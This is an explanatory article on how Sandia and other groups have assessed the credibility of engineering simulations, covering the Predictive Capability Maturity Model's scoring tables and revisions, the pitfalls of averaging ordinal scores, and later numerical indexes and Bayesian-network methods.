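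| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 0 | Green |
| Solution verification | 0 | 2 | 2 | Pink |
| Model validation | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 0 | 3 | 3 | Red |

Green means the work meets or exceeds the requirement. Yellow marks a shortfall of up to one level, pink up to two and red up to three. The Langley engineers used red for any shortfall of two levels or more, so Sandia's extra colour distinguishes a shortfall of two levels from one of three. If WAK had required level 2 throughout, its container model would have been yellow for geometry, physics and code verification, and pink for everything else.

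In Sandia's example, the uncertainty score, shown in red, cannot exceed 2 while solution verification is at 0. The team must raise solution verification to at least 1 before uncertainty can reach the required 3. The colours do not show this dependence, so the red row looks like the first priority.

The colours also do not show how much each improvement would cost. Geometry and validation are both one level short, but a team might improve the geometry by adding parts to the mesh, while better validation often requires new experiments. Oberkampf and colleagues warn that costs rise significantly at higher levels. They found that poor coordination between simulation and experiment was one of the most common and damaging difficulties in validation in the US Department of Energy's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme.

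In 2010, Sandia National Laboratories recommended that projects compare achieved and desired levels to set priorities and allocate resources. The desired levels have to be chosen first, and the 2007 team found that projects struggled to do this. The team still thought it was useful to ask what levels were desired, because the question made developers talk to their customers, particularly where the customer was not paying for the simulation.

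In the 2007 procedure, the assessment comes before the requirements are set, so that assessors will not aim for a target. But a team that already knows its scores may choose requirements it can meet. A customer could reduce both risks by setting the required levels early and keeping them from the assessors.

### Combining scores

Senior reviewers may want a single score instead of six, whether for one large system with several separately assessed subsystems or for a collection of different designs. Oberkampf and colleagues strongly recommend against combining scores this way. The levels within one element have a clear order, but the elements themselves are "apples and oranges". Averaging across elements, the group argues, is like calculating the breaking strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links.

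The chain analogy is a good argument against averaging the scores, but it supports taking the minimum, because a chain breaks at its weakest link. NASA drew that conclusion when it made its overall score the lowest of eight. However, the elements of a simulation are not quite like links in a chain, because a model with crude geometry can still predict the right strain if the missing detail does not affect the strain.

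The Sandia team also accepted that the pressure to condense information "can be irresistible", and later researchers did try to compute a single figure, with indexes or Bayesian methods. As a compromise, the 2007 report recommends that anyone who combines n scores should always present three numbers:

(minimum, sum of the scores / n, maximum)

Its example is a system with four subsystems. The last column below is an addition that shows the lowest score for each element.

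| Element | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Subsystem 3 | Subsystem 4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Code verification | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution verification | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model validation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

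The 24 scores add up to 25.5, so their average is 1.0625. The minimum, average and maximum, rounded to one decimal place, are (0.0, 1.1, 2.0). These three numbers show that the scores vary widely and that at least one is 0, but not that there are three zeros or where they are.

The lowest score for each element is more informative. Geometry and physics reach at least level 1 in every subsystem, while code verification, solution verification and uncertainty quantification are each missing in at least one. A manager could use this to decide to hire someone who can run mesh studies rather than another geometry specialist. However, these minimum scores do not show which subsystem needs the help. They also make the system look worse than any of its parts, because they combine the solution verification score of subsystem 1 with the code verification score of subsystem 2.

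Models with different weaknesses can also get the same triple. Subsystem 1 and WAK's container, as scored above, both have a minimum of 0, an average of 0.83 and a maximum of 1.5. But subsystem 1 has no solution verification, so its team should refine the mesh, while the container model has no real uncertainty analysis, so its team should vary the inputs.

### What an average assumes

The levels are ordinal, meaning that their numbers give only an order, so any other numbers in the same order would describe the evidence equally well. Averaging the scores assumes that the step from level 0 to level 1 equals the step from level 2 to level 3, which nothing in the definitions supports.

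If one project scores 2 on every element and another scores (3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0), their averages are 2 and 1.83, so the first seems more mature. Renumbering level 3 as level 5 would keep the levels in the same order and change nothing about either project, but the second project's average would rise to (5 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 2.83. The second project ranks higher whenever level 3 counts for more than 3⅓. Someone who numbered the levels by their cost might well choose such a value, since the higher levels cost significantly more.

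Some comparisons of averages are still valid despite this objection. Subsystem 4 scores at least as high as subsystem 2 on every element and higher on most, so its average will be higher under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. Averages are unreliable when each subsystem scores higher than the other on some element. Subsystem 3 scores higher on solution verification, while subsystem 4 scores higher on physics, code verification and uncertainty quantification, so which one is more mature depends on how much each element matters for the decision.

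Renumbering the levels cannot change which project has the lower minimum or the higher maximum. The median, or middle score, also depends only on order. In the four-subsystem example the median is 1, so the Sandia team could have used it instead of the average and lost little.

Even taking the minimum score assumes that a 1 in code verification is comparable with a 1 in validation. The general definitions of the levels partly support this, since level 1 always means some informal assessment, but they do not show that weak code verification is as dangerous as weak validation. The limit on validation scores also assumes that scores are comparable across elements.

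### What each summary hides

A team could raise five elements from 0 to 3, and its minimum score would stay at 0 until it also raised the sixth. The minimum is therefore useful as a warning but poor for tracking progress.

The average hides missing elements. If the missing element in that example is uncertainty quantification, the team still averages 2.5, although nobody has considered how uncertain the prediction is. When solution verification is missing, the limit on scores lowers the average a little. The best possible profile is then (3, 3, 3, 0, 2, 2), which averages 2.17, still higher than a project at level 2 throughout.

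The full profile of six scores avoids both faults. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) repeats an argument made at Sandia two years earlier, that an index loses too much information and implies "a quantitative formality that is likely to be deceptive". Sandia's teams typically used a radar plot instead, which marks each score on its own spoke and joins the marks into a polygon.

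A radar plot can also mislead, because the area of its polygon depends on the order of the spokes. The uneven project's polygon is nearly twice as large when its scores are drawn in the order (3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0) as when they are drawn in the order (3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 0). A bar chart does not have this problem.

A profile also omits the evidence behind a score and the score's importance for the decision. For example, the 0.5 for the validation of WAK's model does not show that engineers had dropped a real container three times. Hills and colleagues removed the word "Maturity" from the headings of the levels because it suggested grades, and they wanted the levels to represent categories. Eckert and colleagues later told engineers that the model is not "an absolute number or a score", and that teams must discuss the supporting evidence when they present the results.

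## How Sandia used and revised the model, 2008 to the 2020s

Sandia began revising the 2007 table within a year. Each cell covered several activities but allowed only one score. In 2008 Martin Pilch started a second generation, which kept the six elements but divided them into 25 sub-elements with separate scores. In 2011 Pilch and others produced a third, which defined maturity by the quality of the evidence that a team had dealt with each sub-element.

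Sandia published neither version. Dean Dobranich, a Sandia analyst, built a scoring spreadsheet that several teams used and liked. But when Hills and colleagues reviewed the model in 2012 and 2013, they found that teams still differed widely in how they read the table, how rigorously they applied it and what they thought it was for. All five reviewers had helped to develop, apply or review such assessments, and one of them, Timothy Trucano, had co-written the 2007 report. The reviewers also sought out some of the model's most vocal critics.

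### What the review found

The descriptions in the cells were sometimes so vague that even specialists in verification and validation could interpret them in several ways. The assessment procedure also varied. Sometimes a single analyst filled in the table quickly, and sometimes a team of analysts, code developers and experimenters agreed on scores over a series of meetings. A manager comparing two sets of scores would need to know which procedure produced each.

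The main benefit was that members of assessment teams talked to each other more. Assessments had improved communication with the customer or led a programme to change its plans in only a few application areas. People who had worked in teams were generally more positive than those who had worked alone. Opinions ranged from one participant who was glad to have learned a lot to another who called it "a waste of my time, my customer trusts me", an attitude the 2007 model was supposed to replace.

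Many people at Sandia had also come to believe that a simulation must reach level 2 to support the nuclear weapons programme. No document required this, but the 2007 report noted that level 2 commonly suits high-consequence decisions, and later versions of the table printed similar guidance at the top of each column. Weapons engineers could easily take this guidance as a requirement. Hills and colleagues rejected the rule because simulations with elements below level 2 often give decision makers useful information.

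A uniform target also ignores differences between elements. In the fracture project that Rider and colleagues describe, the programme initially set a target of level 2 for all six elements, and the team fell short in both solution verification and validation. The people involved then had to agree on a plan to close the gaps or on a lower target. Rider and colleagues acknowledge that money, time or technical limits often prevent teams from closing such gaps. Lowering a target can be sensible if the missing work would not affect the decision, but if teams do it routinely, the target is no longer a requirement.

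The reviewers had planned to improve only the assessment procedure, but they soon found the third generation's wording too unclear to test any procedure with, so they rewrote the table as well. They traced both problems to the lack of a clear purpose. They thought Sandia could not establish one unless its managers committed to controlling how people used the results.

### Taking "maturity" out of the levels

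The revised spreadsheet had a main sheet for the scores and separate sheets for the descriptions. For each level, the reviewers added the kind of evidence expected and what a team must do beyond the level below. The second addition helps managers plan, because they can estimate the cost of a specific piece of work more easily than the cost of moving "from 1 to 2".

They also deleted the word "maturity" and the guidance on consequences from the column headings, leaving only "Level 0" to "Level 3". People had complained about the implied grades. Deleting the guidance removed the apparent basis for the level 2 rule, and the reviewers made clear that teams could choose a different target for each element.

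Hills and colleagues maintain that grading simulations was never the model's goal, and they blame unclear writing for the misunderstanding. This is hard to reconcile with the 2007 procedure, which included scores in tenths and a colour for each shortfall. In the same year as the review, Kelly, Rider and colleagues proposed using the model for simulators of computer hardware in *I Don't Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero*. They thought few of these simulators made defensible predictions. Rider was also one of the five reviewers, yet he and his co-authors wrote that under the model each technical area is "examined, graded". Under the new headings, teams still had to record a number from 0 to 3 and compare it with a target.

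### The trial on four weapons applications

The reviewers tested the revised spreadsheet on four applications. Each team was supposed to include an analyst, a code developer, an experimenter, a customer and a specialist in the model, who usually acted as facilitator. To make the assessments more consistent, the reviewers trained a pool of these specialists in six sessions totaling nine hours, each covering roughly one element. The trainees' comments led to changes in the spreadsheet during the sessions. Much more training happened informally, in corridor conversations and answers to questions.

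| Application | People | Meetings | Earlier experience of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airflow around a B61 bomb carried by an aircraft | 6 | 1 introductory, 1 assessment, plus individual conversations | Medium |
| Safety of a full weapon system exposed to heat | 8 | 1 introductory, 1 assessment | Medium |
| Transistor models for a programme replacing tests in the Sandia Pulsed Reactor (QASPR) | 11 | 1 introductory, 1 assessment, 1 follow-up | High |
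| Neutron tube, a weapon component | 9 | 1 introductory, 2 assessment | Medium |

The numbers include facilitators and stakeholders, and the teams were not a random sample of Sandia's engineers. Dobranich, who had built the original spreadsheet, was an analyst on the heat safety team. Angel Urbina, one of the reviewers, facilitated the neutron tube assessment, and the leader of the QASPR team also moderated its discussion. People with less experience of the model would probably have found it harder to use.

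### What the teams thought

All four teams saw some value in the process. The B61 team found a gap in its validation hierarchy, the series of tests from single parts to the full system, and realised it needed better documentation throughout. It also compared the assessment to a high-quality project review. In the QASPR discussion, analysts learned they would need more formal checks of their input and output files before anyone could use their simulations to approve a component.

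The B61 and neutron tube teams both called the assessment "too complicated, too subjective". The B61 team could not see how each sub-element related to credibility, and the neutron tube team thought the process took too many resources to apply everywhere. The heat safety team found it tiring to learn a new definition for every sub-element and reported that opinions of the model were polarised. Uncertainty quantification was by far the hardest element to score.

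The lowest level caused particular frustration. The B61 team asked whether a 0 meant "nothing done, or nothing worthwhile", and found such scores very discouraging. The distinction also matters for planning. For example, a team that has done no mesh study could receive the same score as one that has done a poor study, although the first may need to start a study and the second may only need to repeat its study with finer meshes.

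Some problems did not come from the table itself. Scheduling a meeting for a large team took about a month, and some important contributors did not want to come. Customers were reluctant to set target levels and tended to leave the choice to the simulation experts, who could then end up setting the standard for their own work. The B61 team reported that its stakeholder had too little interest or knowledge to choose. The team also considered a formal credibility assessment premature, because Sandia had no formal process for most of the underlying work, including validation.

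These complaints call for different remedies. Several teams wanted a simpler assessment, and some asked for a "lite" version for small projects. But the heat safety team had trouble giving one score to a system with many components and physical effects, some modelled well and others badly. It suggested several separate assessments, each covering two or three effects or components. That would make the individual scores more meaningful but require more meetings.

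### Do assessors agree?

The heat safety team also provided the trial's only direct evidence on how well assessors agreed. When several members scored the same sub-element, the team found "relatively large scatter" in their scores. It reached a consensus in an ad hoc way, partly because there were so many sub-elements. Hills and colleagues do not publish the individual scores, so readers cannot tell how much they typically differed.

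Some of this scatter may have been useful. An experimenter may know of a test that the code developer doesn't know about, and discussion lets the team correct the lower score. But if two members know the same facts and interpret "most major features" differently, discussion will produce an agreed score without making the wording clearer for the next team. The trial did not separate these two causes of scatter.

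It also could not show whether a second team would have given the same scores, because only one team assessed each application. The trials of software appraisals had two groups rate the same evidence without conferring. A similar test for simulations would give two teams the same documents, collect their scores before any discussion and measure how much more often they agreed than chance would predict. A harder test would let each team gather its own evidence. Hills and colleagues made consistency a goal, meaning roughly that the same process should lead to the same results, but did not claim to have achieved it.

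The missing comparison matters because small differences in scores can change what a project does. For the validation of WAK's waste container, a strict assessor could give 0.5 and a lenient one 1.5 from the same evidence. If the required level were 2, the first score would put the project in pink and the second in yellow. A manager might pay for new experiments in one case and accept the gap in the other. Comparisons between projects are even less reliable because different people usually score them. The B61 team doubted that its results were standardised enough for such comparisons.

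Decision makers may also be influenced by who presents the result. Sandia had no formal process for judging the credibility of its analyses of whether a weapon's performance exceeds its requirements by a safe margin. In *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, Schroeder warns that if each analyst reports credibility differently, decision makers will interpret the results according to who did the work. Psychological studies have found that a speaker's perceived expertise, and even accent, can affect how much people trust a message. A common format should reduce this effect, but if its scores depend on the assessor, it may make personal judgements look more objective than they are.

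### The fourth generation

After the trial, Hills and colleagues revised the model again. They first added conditions that a project must meet before anyone assesses it, because assessing a project that lacks these basics would only confirm that little is known about the simulation. The team must know the application and the customer's requirements, and must include people with enough expertise to understand the results. The team must also be able to build a mesh and run the problem on available computers, and must have at least one comparison with physical data.

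The project must also have a PIRT, because many of the new descriptions refer to "major" effects or high-priority items, which an assessor can identify only from the PIRT's ranking of effects. This requirement was hard to meet because some of the trial applications had no adequate PIRT and some participants did not know what one was. Hills and colleagues were also inconsistent about it. They wrote that an assessment cannot take place without a PIRT, but their new table has a PIRT sub-element that assigns level 0 to projects without one.

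The assessment itself then has six steps:

1. The team checks that the project meets the conditions.
2. It holds a first meeting to explain the process and the spreadsheet.
3. It selects the elements and sub-elements relevant to the customer's needs.
4. Members individually score the sub-elements they know about.
5. They meet to discuss their scores and try to agree.
6. They hold a final meeting on the lessons learned and what the results should change.

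Scoring alone before the discussion lets members commit to a score before they hear a senior colleague's opinion, and lets the team see where it disagrees. But because members score only what they know, some sub-elements may get only one score, in which case the team can't see any disagreement about them.

If the team cannot agree on a score, it records the range. The reviewers had dropped radar plots from the first revision, but the heat safety team missed having them and a review panel asked for their return. The new plots show the lowest, average and highest score for each element. Suppose three members score a sub-element 1, 1 and 3. The plot would show 1, 1.7 and 3, which would prompt a manager to ask what the third member knows that the others do not. The reviewers also allowed the median, here 1, in place of the average. These three numbers describe differences between assessors, whereas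 the three summary numbers in the 2007 report describe differences between parts of a project.

The final table had nine elements and 39 sub-elements, even though the revision responded to complaints about complexity. One new element grades how well the team understands the customer's needs. Two more cover experimental data, one for calibrating material models and the other for validation. The reviewers combined the old element for physics and material models with validation, and split validation into the overall hierarchy and its individual components.

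Dividing validation fixed a weakness of the 2007 table, where the relevance of the tests and the measurement of accuracy shared one scale. In the new table, a comparison by eye earns level 1 for accuracy, and a separate sub-element covers the distance between the tests and the application. That sub-element works as follows:

| Level | Relationship between tests and application |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has assessed it |
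| 1 | The application lies entirely outside the tested conditions |
| 2 | The application lies partly outside them |
| 3 | The application lies entirely within them |

A team that plans to use a simulation in conditions it cannot test will therefore never reach level 3, however good its work is. The lower level describes the evidence fairly, since extrapolation is always riskier, and it is another reason not to set a uniform target.

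Some of the new wording was still ambiguous. A project's definition of its validation hierarchy is graded level 1 if the hierarchy is incomplete, and level 2 if the hierarchy is incomplete but more than one tier has been defined. A project that has defined two of four tiers fits both descriptions. Careful assessors would presumably choose the higher level, but the new wording was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

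### The analyst's skill

The reviewers also drafted an element for grading the people who run the simulations. It covered their training, the record of the modelling approach in similar applications, whether the user and the rigour of the work suited the customer's needs, and peer review. They thought it was especially needed when a project outsources its analysis, because the customer may know nothing about the analyst. But they left it out, calling it "too hot to handle" for the time being, and recommended considering it for future versions.

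Their report explains the phrase only by a general wish to avoid divisive issues. NASA's experience suggests the reason, since analysts there objected to the factor for people's qualifications more than to any other. The problem might have been worse at Sandia, where the analyst would have sat in the same meeting as the colleagues and customer discussing the score. Participants already disliked the suggestion of grades when the assessment covered only their simulations.

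Another gap the reviewers recorded is that verification shows that a numerical method works as designed, but not that it is a good choice for the problem. In simulations of turbulence or shock waves, the method can affect the answer nearly as much as the physical model does.

Hills and colleagues recommended freezing the fourth generation for several years so that analysts would not have to work with a model that kept changing. The B61 team had said that such changes had already hurt adoption. The reviewers also listed questions from Pilch that they had not answered, including whether any version of the model helps analysts do better analysis and how to measure its benefits against its cost. The trial could not have answered either question, because it did not compare assessed projects with similar unassessed ones.

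### From scores to guided discussion

By 2015 Rider and colleagues had come to see the model "more as a communication and planning tool than a vehicle for assessment". They advised teams to consider its contents seriously and to justify leaving anything out. They also noted that engineers often saw verification and validation as an imposition, like a medical examination that may bring unwelcome news.

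The slides that Sandia's facilitators used reflect this change. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, Mullins, Beghini and colleagues (2018) turned the sub-elements into questions. Those for geometry include whether the analysts left out bolts, holes or cables, and whether anyone ran the simulation with and without such features to see the effect. Under the second question, a team can get credit for showing that a simplification is harmless, which was not possible with the 2007 table. One person takes responsibility for each element, summarizes the findings and keeps track of unfinished work. The slides have six elements and 27 sub-elements, so the nine-element version of 2013 had not become the standard.

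Beghini and Mullins (2019), in *V&V Credibility*, suggest a meeting of at least two hours to explain the model and start on the spreadsheet. They recommend two facilitators, one to guide the conversation and one to take notes, and a round-table format so that the loudest person does not decide the result. This is sensible protection against a false consensus. But they also tell teams that the model is not for "criticizing and poking holes in analysis credibility", although they list finding gaps in the evidence among its main purposes. The advice may help nervous analysts speak openly, but a reviewer who takes it too literally could miss a serious fault.

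They also proposed replacing the levels with the percentage of planned activities that a team had completed. The team would first agree how much rigour the model needs. For instance, a model that the customer will use as it stands might need only a one-on-one review and a mesh study, and a team that had done both would score 100 per cent. Beghini and Mullins warn that this score does not mean the model is 100 per cent credible. The percentage is easier to score than a level and gives a team a clear list of tasks, but it measures progress against a plan, so a project with a modest plan could score higher than one that had done far more work on an ambitious plan.

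Their working definition of credibility combines the pedigree of a result with the customer's acceptance of it. Pedigree covers the maturity of the tools, the extent of validation and uncertainty analysis, and the rigour of the work. Acceptance matters because evidence nobody understands will not help a decision. But including it in the definition means that a more persuasive presentation could make a simulation more "credible" without any new evidence, which is a risk when facilitators encourage teams to tell a "credibility story".

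### Judging experiments without scores

Validation depends on experiments, but Sandia had no widely accepted way to judge their quality. In *Experimental Credibility and its Role in Model Validation and Decision Making* (2017), Kieweg and Witkowski proposed one for tests of large systems and components. They noted that a test can meet the customer's specification and still be unsuitable for validation. For example, engineers may record whether a dropped container survives but not the exact angle at which it lands, which an analyst needs to reproduce the impact.

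Their list includes the fidelity of the hardware, checks on the software that controls the test and processes the data, confirmation of the measurements, and whether the experimenters recorded the conditions completely enough. A second tool covers experimental uncertainty. Other researchers had used levels to assess experiments, as Oberkampf and Barton Smith did in 2014 when they graded the completeness of benchmark experiments in fluid dynamics. Kieweg and Witkowski deliberately used open-ended questions instead. Witkowski had worked on the 2013 review, and the two concluded from it that a summary score is "artificial and misleading".

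With written answers, an assessor can explain that a test had excellent strain gauges but poorly known material properties, which a single level would hide. But written answers take more reading, and a manager cannot easily use them to follow ten experiments over several years. Assessments without scores are still subjective, because two experts may disagree about whether the experimenters recorded the conditions well enough, but the reasons for the disagreement are easier to see. Kieweg and Witkowski had not yet tried their tools with working teams.

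### The Credibility Framework

*A Framework for End-to-End Computation Simulation Credibility Workflow* (Orient, Clay and Verstraete, 2020) reported that existing practice relied on several spreadsheets with no central point of access. The evidence might be "hearsay", and the final reviewers could spend considerable time collecting it. Sandia and a small company, NexGen Analytics, therefore developed the Credibility Framework, software that keeps the PIRT, the assessment and the supporting files together.

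An analyst attaches files to a sub-element, such as the results of a mesh study for numerical error, and a reviewer can open them from the same screen. Each assessor records a level and a comment, and the software stores the person's role, such as customer, analyst or experimenter. This record could show whether code developers consistently give higher scores than experimenters, which the 2013 report could not. The software then averages the responses, which is convenient for a summary plot but hides the disagreement that the 2013 plots were designed to show.

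Teams can also change the elements, levels and descriptions through Excel files. One of Orient and colleagues' examples uses levels 0 to 3, and another uses low, medium and high rigour. This flexibility lets an organisation match the effort to the decision, so a quick design study doesn't need the same evidence as a simulation used to help approve a weapon. It also made the approach easier to extend, and Sandia has since written a version for machine-learned models. However, "level 2" may mean different things in different configurations.

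Sandia later released the software as open source. Sandia News' *Credibility Framework for Intrinsic Credibility Evidence in Analysis Workflows* describes its use on three demonstration simulations: the flow and heating of a re-entry vehicle, the vibration of a bulkhead assembly and the mechanics of a bolted joint. The software was meant to produce credibility evidence as part of the modelling, instead of leaving it to be assembled afterwards. This matters most when reproducing the evidence takes a lot of computing time. One uncertainty study of the B61-12 bomb took a week on the Trinity supercomputer at Los Alamos, with 120 runs that each used 1,200 processors for several hours.

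A linked file lets reviewers check a score, but they still have to judge whether the mesh study was any good. The developers saw lack of adoption as the main risk and said they needed support from managers, as Hills and colleagues had in 2013. Sandia News reports that the W80-4 and W87-1 weapons programmes used the framework and that Sandia also used it to train new engineers.

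## Attempts to compute a credibility number, 2010 to the present

While Sandia's engineers were moving from scores towards guided discussion, other researchers tried to calculate how far to trust a simulation. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory and Clemson University built a formula from validation data, and a group at North Carolina State University calculated the probability that a simulation is adequate for a nuclear safety analysis. Both methods use the accuracy of the simulation's results, which Oberkampf and colleagues had largely kept out of Sandia's scores.

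### The Predictive Maturity Index

Hemez, Atamturktur and Unal (2009), in *Defining predictive maturity for validated numerical simulations*, proposed the first of these methods, the Predictive Maturity Index. They tried it on a model of beryllium metal in *Demonstrating the Improvement of Predictive Maturity of a Computational Model* (2010). They objected that most existing measures considered only how well a model fits the available tests, and ignored how much of its intended range those tests cover. Their index has three ingredients:

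- **Coverage (C)** is the share of the intended range of conditions that the tests enclose. For beryllium, the conditions are temperature and strain rate (how fast the metal deforms), so each test is a point on a chart. The analyst draws the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, and divides its area by the area of the whole range.
- **The number of knobs (K)** is the number of parameters that analysts can adjust to fit the data. The index falls as K rises, because a model with many knobs can match almost anything.
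- **Discrepancy (D)** is the disagreement that remains after calibration, apart from measurement error. A statistical procedure estimates it, and the analyst divides it by the size of the predictions.

The formula combines them as follows:

PMI = C × (R/K)^a × (1 − D)^b × exp[(1 − C²)^c − D²]

R is a typical number of knobs for models of the same kind. Hemez and colleagues set R to 5 and chose the exponents a = ½, b = ¼ and c = 2. An index of 0 means no maturity and 1 means perfect maturity.

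The beryllium model predicts how the metal hardens as it deforms, and it has seven adjustable parameters. Hemez and colleagues calibrated it repeatedly, adding tests each time.

| Number of tests | Coverage | Discrepancy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 0.6% | 21.8% |
| 6 | 34.2% | 9.7% | 60.8% |
| 7 | 55.6% | 11.8% | 72.4% |
| 8 | 55.6% | 11.2% | 72.6% |
| 9 | 62.7% | 12.0% | 73.1% |
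| 10 | 74.3% | 16.9% | 71.2% |

With ten tests, the four factors in the formula are 0.743 × 0.845 × 0.955 × 1.189, which gives 0.712.

When the number of calibration tests rose from five to ten, the index more than tripled, even though the discrepancy grew from 0.6 to 17 per cent. The first five tests all involved very fast deformation, and the model could fit that narrow range almost perfectly. The later tests were far slower and exposed errors the model already had. An engineer who needs the whole range of deformation rates is better off knowing about a 17 per cent error than having a close fit to part of the range. But an engineer who needs only fast deformation might prefer the model calibrated on five tests, despite its index of 22 per cent.

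In *A Forecasting Metric for Predictive Modeling* (in *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*), Atamturktur, Hemez and Unal take a more severe view of a rise in discrepancy. If the discrepancy stays stable as experimenters explore new conditions, the model's assumptions may hold there, but if it increases, the new tests may have invalidated them. On that reading, the slow tests counted against the beryllium model while its index was rising.

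### A plateau in the formula

The index hardly changed after the seventh test. Hemez and colleagues took this as an illustration of their hypothesis that a model can reach maturity with enough experiments. However, the formula itself produces much of the plateau. With c = 2, coverage enters the index as

f(C) = C × exp[(1 − C²)²]

and the slope of the logarithm of f is (1 − 2C²)²/C. This is zero when C² = ½, or at a coverage of about 71 per cent. Raising coverage from 56 to 74 per cent, as the last three tests did, therefore increases the index by only about 1 per cent of its value. Any model with a fairly steady discrepancy would have seemed to mature at that point.

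The penalty for adjustable parameters also caps the score of a model with seven of them at √(5/7), or about 0.85, however thoroughly engineers test it. A model with three could score above 1, which is supposed to be the maximum.

Hemez and colleagues expected critics to call the exponents arbitrary, so they varied all three and looked for the worst result. With changes of up to 48 per cent, the index for ten tests stayed at 60 per cent or more, and the trend across the tests kept its shape. They concluded that users need not worry much about the exponents. This conclusion is reasonable for tracking progress, but if a customer required 70 per cent, the choice of exponents would determine whether the model passed.

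The index also distinguished between versions of the model. It fell when the group replaced one function with a cruder one, and fell further when they switched off hardening. The comparison suggested that two high-temperature tests had been worth more than the better function. Such comparisons can help a manager choose between paying for experiments and paying for model development.

With the formula, assessors don't have to decide whether the beryllium work deserves a 1 or a 2, but someone has to choose the exponents, the reference number of knobs and the boundaries of the intended range. Halving that range could double the coverage without any new tests. The formula also has no term for numerical error, so an analyst could use calibration to offset the effects of a coarse mesh and get a better index as a result.

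### Scoring a suite of reactor codes

The Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL), an American research programme, still assigned scores by hand but linked them to an indexed record of evidence. Its software, VERA, is a suite of codes that engineers combine differently for each problem. *Initial Verification and Validation Assessment for VERA* (Jones, Hetzler and colleagues, 2017) covers three problems, including departure from nucleate boiling, in which steam blankets a fuel rod, which then overheats.

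The assessors expanded Sandia's six elements to eight. They separated software quality from code verification because CASL had worked hard on software quality but neglected code verification. They also scored validation separately for tests of single effects and tests of whole assemblies. For each problem, experts ranked the physical effects in a PIRT. The assessors turned the ranking into requirements, assigned these to individual codes, collected the evidence and only then gave scores.

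*Updated Verification and Validation Assessment for VERA* (Jones, Mattie and colleagues, 2019) gives these scores for the boiling problem. The last column comes from its summary of the evidence for the problem as a whole.

| Element | MPACT (neutrons) | CTF (coolant channels) | STAR-CCM+ (detailed flow) | Whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
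| Physics and material model fidelity | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Software quality | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Code verification | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Solution verification | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate effects validation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Integral effects validation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2017 assessment found code and solution verification "very sparse", and by 2019 CASL had invested in both. The assessment was meant to prompt such spending and may have done so. It had less effect on uncertainty quantification, which was lacking in both years.

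The scores are not entirely consistent, since all three codes score 2 for code verification but the problem as a whole scores only 1. The lower score might be justified because coupled codes are harder to verify than single ones, or the assessors may have updated only one of the two tables.

CASL also calculated gaps in the physics by subtracting a code's capability from the importance of each effect. Two-phase flow, for example, had an importance of 3 and a capability of 1, so the gap was 2. This subtraction assumes that the steps on an ordinal scale are equal, and the arithmetic was sometimes wrong. The grids that hold the fuel rods apart had an importance of 3 and a capability of 2, but the table lists a gap of 2 instead of 1. Jones and colleagues admit that the scoring is subjective but describe the process as "open for review, dispute, and update". The grid error supports that description,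 since readers can find it only because the team published both scores and the rule.

### Credibility as an argument

Two members of the CASL team, Paridhi Athe and Nam Dinh, wanted to calculate the scores from the evidence. They started from goal structuring notation, which safety engineers use to diagram an argument. The main claim, such as "this simulation is adequate for this accident", goes at the top, with supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combined this notation with maturity assessment to judge models that predict the point at which heat transfer from the fuel suddenly worsens. Engineers use these models to set a plant's safety limits.

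A diagram shows what each claim depends on, but not how strongly the evidence supports it. In *A framework for assessment of predictive capability maturity and its application*, Athe and Dinh therefore converted the diagram into a Bayesian network, in which each claim has a table of probabilities that depend on the claims beneath it. They tried the method on the validation of a code for CASL's boiling problem. The network gives a probability for each maturity level, and so includes uncertainty that a single score would omit.

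To compare elements, they assigned a utility to each level and used these utilities to convert the probabilities into a distance, from 0 to 1, between achieved and target maturity. The distance depends heavily on the utilities chosen, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the network gives levels 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. If the levels are worth 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the expected utility is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of level 3. If an analyst thinks that low levels are nearly useless and values the four levels at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the same probabilities give a shortfall of 0.58.

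Athe and Dinh also drew on the analytic hierarchy process, a common way of obtaining weights from experts, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The experts compare two criteria at a time. Suppose one expert considers validation results twice as important as the applicability of the data, and applicability twice as important as the quality of the process. The weights are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If a project scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on these criteria, its weighted total is 0.64. An expert who ranks applicability above validation results and swaps the first two weights gets 0.44 from the same scores.

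A survey can establish only what its respondents think about such weights. The City of Lappeenranta's *Multicriteria Decision-Making (MCDM)*, which explains a survey of local stakeholders in Finland, nevertheless maintains that the weights "are not subject to speculation" because a survey can ascertain them. The University of Idaho's *Analytic hierarchy process* is more careful and presents the method as an aid to decisions based on subjective judgements. The method's comparisons spare experts from inventing a whole set of weights at once and can expose contradictions in their answers, but they cannot show that validation results matter twice as much as applicability.

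A weighted total, like any average, can also hide a fatal weakness. A Bayesian network can prevent this because its probability tables can make one claim worthless whenever another fails.

### A small network with numbers

Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, simplified the maturity levels to yes and no. In their network, a simulation is adequate if it matches the test data and the data apply to the real case. Applicability depends on whether the tests involve the same physics as the real case (relevance) and cover its conditions (scaling), and whether the measurements are good enough.

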